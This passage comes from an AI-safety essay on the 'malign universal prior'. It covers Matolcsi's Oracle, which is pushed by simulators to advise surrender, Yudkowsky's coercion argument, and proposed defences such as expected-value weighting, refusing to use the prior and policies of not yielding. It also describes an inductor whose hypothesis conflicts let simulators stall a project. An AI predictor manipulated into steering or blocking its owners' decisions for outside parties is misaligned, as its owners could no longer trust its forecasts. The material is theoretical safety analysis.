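Kosoy thinks the details of Solomonoff induction matter little to her story. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, goes further and leaves out the universal prior almost entirely. He imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity, in a dispute with an alien civilization, must either go to war or give up territory. People ask the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of each choice, looking back ten years later.

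The ordinary evidence favors war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only itself and its observations would take very little compute, so there may be millions of such simulations for every real crisis. One reason to run them would be to influence Oracles in the real world. The Oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values are, so simulators would tend to show it a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war.

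Suppose the real President has a 90 per cent chance of approving the war, but the President never approves it in any of a million simulations. The Oracle then gives approval a probability of slightly less than one in a million, and advises surrender without lying.

The simulators in this story don't need to know which universal machine the Oracle uses, so choosing the machine at random won't hide the Oracle from them. They look for a decision that will shape much of a universe, made by people who rely on a predictor whose observations take little compute to simulate. Matolcsi matches each part of his argument to Christiano's. Simulators in a large universe, who can run many simulations, replace Christiano's simulators in a universe with a short description. The number of simulations replaces the simplicity of the place where Christiano's simulators write their data. Matolcsi says that if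 civilizations can't arise in very simple universes, the argument can use universes like ours instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) describes a similar danger that doesn't involve the universal prior. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs like the target, so that the target couldn't tell whether it was one of them. Yudkowsky was concerned about goals that refer to the causes of the AI's sense data. For example, if an AI is supposed to serve whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives, a simulator can try to become their most probable cause.

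Some commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that the Oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values, since simulators with almost any values might run such simulations. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power would learn something, and that a little information is enough. He also thinks simulators of every kind want people to hand power to an AI that works out what all the possible simulators want and serves them. If so, an Oracle could know which decisions they favor without knowing who they are.

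Another commenter proposed hiding from small simulations by letting a falling leaf make your decisions, so that you go one way if it hits the left side of your face and the other way if it hits the right. A simulation of one person couldn't reproduce the weather that moved the leaf. The reply was that simulators could use a random number generator instead and learn just as much about how people decide. That works for collecting statistics, but simulators who want to copy one particular person's record would still lose one bit for each such leaf, unless the real leaf's path was truly random, in which case the intended model would lose that bit too.

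Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. In the real world, the decision affects a large part of the universe, while in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only what the simulators provided. If the real decision matters a trillion times as much as a simulated one, it outweighs a million simulations by a million to one. An Oracle that weighted its answers by these stakes would recommend war. Such low-compute simulations would no longer influence it, so simulators would have no reason to run them for this purpose.

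Simulators could still offer the Oracle's owners something valuable outside the simulation. Matolcsi considers this a fair deal and thinks people should let it influence them.

Christiano recommended a similar approach to Kosoy in the comments under Xu's essay. The agent would choose actions by their expected value and use induction only as a tool for that purpose. It would then matter less that simulators dominate the predictions of the agent's own experiences. But the agent has to know what is valuable. Christiano noted that if it learns this by predicting a human from its observations, simulators can target those predictions instead. A commenter under Taylor's post had made the same objection to learning values by watching a teacher. The method therefore removes ordinary decisions as a target for simulators, but the learning of values can remain their main target.

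### Refusing to use the prior

An inductor that nobody consults isn't worth influencing. Xu takes this further, arguing from symmetry that the way we reason is evidence about how others reason, so if we decide that the universal prior is too dangerous to use, civilizations elsewhere may decide the same. In the end, nobody would use it for decisions or waste resources trying to influence it.

Xu notes that this fails if some civilizations don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. In a universe with enormous computing power, people might be able to base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it, before anyone has thought about simulators. Civilizations would also be tempted to cheat, because the prior would be safe to use if everyone else's refusal to use it had made the simulators give up.

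The refusals could increase the risk to those who keep using the universal prior. If 1,023 of every 1,024 possible targets drop out and the simulators put in the same effort, each remaining target gets ten bits more of their weight. The remaining targets are safer only if their decisions are worth too little to justify the simulators' search.

An inductor could also decline to act only when its leading hypotheses disagree. Kosoy mentions such confidence thresholds, but a system that pauses at every tiny conflict will always be pausing. Christiano pointed out that tolerating some disagreement is dangerous if simulators have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. If the inductor ignores hypotheses with less than a billionth of the weight, its owners are protected only while the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the simulators'. Even then, simulators who want a project stopped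 can succeed by causing a disagreement, so the inductor remains attractive to them, although it is useless to simulators who want it to do something.

### Policies of not yielding

A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suspects that the problem is more about decision theory than the theory of prediction. In the commenter's view, simulators will simulate an agent's observations only if they expect to influence the agent. They have no reason to simulate an agent that wouldn't act differently because of them, so the commenter puts the probability of such a simulation at zero for an agent that doesn't take it into account.

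The policy doesn't have to be perfect. If control of a decision is worth 1 to the simulators and an attempt uses resources worth 0.01, they won't target an agent that yields less than 1 per cent of the time. But if an attempt uses almost no resources, even a tiny chance of yielding makes an agent worth targeting.

Another participant objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply a decision theory, and that its beliefs come from the prior. To the agent, a simulators' hypothesis looks like any other belief about the world. The agent can't decide to ignore its beliefs because simulators are manipulating them, since the idea that they are being manipulated is also a belief. The first commenter replied by appealing to *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would follow if the agent's own reasoning led to a different choice, but conceded that nobody has formalized them.

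Refusing to yield seems more promising against threats and rewards than against false forecasts. An agent that believes simulators will punish it for going to war can recognize the threat and go to war anyway. The camera's owners see only a forecast that their factory will fail. If they can't tell whether simulators or the intended model produced it, they can't refuse to yield without also ignoring the intended model's forecasts.

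To be deterred, simulators also have to know that the agent won't yield. A civilization that knows only statistics about inductors can't tell a resolute inductor from a weak one, so it may target the resolute one anyway. If one in ten inductors of a type is resolute, the average value of targeting that type falls by only a tenth. Resolute inductors would be better protected if most inductors of their type had the same policy, or if simulators could examine their design.

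### Whether the inductor's beliefs follow what simulators do

Christiano told Cohen that the simulators also can't manipulate an inductor unless its beliefs about them depend on what they actually do. He thought this dependence might vary with the kind of inductor and how long it has to reason.

If an inductor only reasons about simulators, its prediction may depend only weakly on their actual policy. Suppose a real change in that policy would change the prediction in only one case out of 1,000. A decision worth 1 to the simulators then gives them a reason to act worth at most 0.001, and they may drop the inductor from their list. Wyeth lists a related obstacle to the argument, which is that Predictoria has to reason about Adversaria but should also be simple, so its reasoning would presumably be approximate. A commenter under *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* similarly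 thought that everything depends on how people get access to an uncomputable prior and what kind of approximation they use.

An inductor that fails Christiano's condition can be protected from simulators and still make wrong predictions. If an Oracle believes that simulators will punish a war regardless of what they actually do, the simulators have no reason to simulate it, but it will still advise surrender. Matolcsi's Oracle could make this mistake even if nobody had ever simulated it. Better reasoning about what civilizations actually do would correct the mistake, but it would also make the Oracle's beliefs depend on those civilizations' choices, which would give them a reason to start simulating it.
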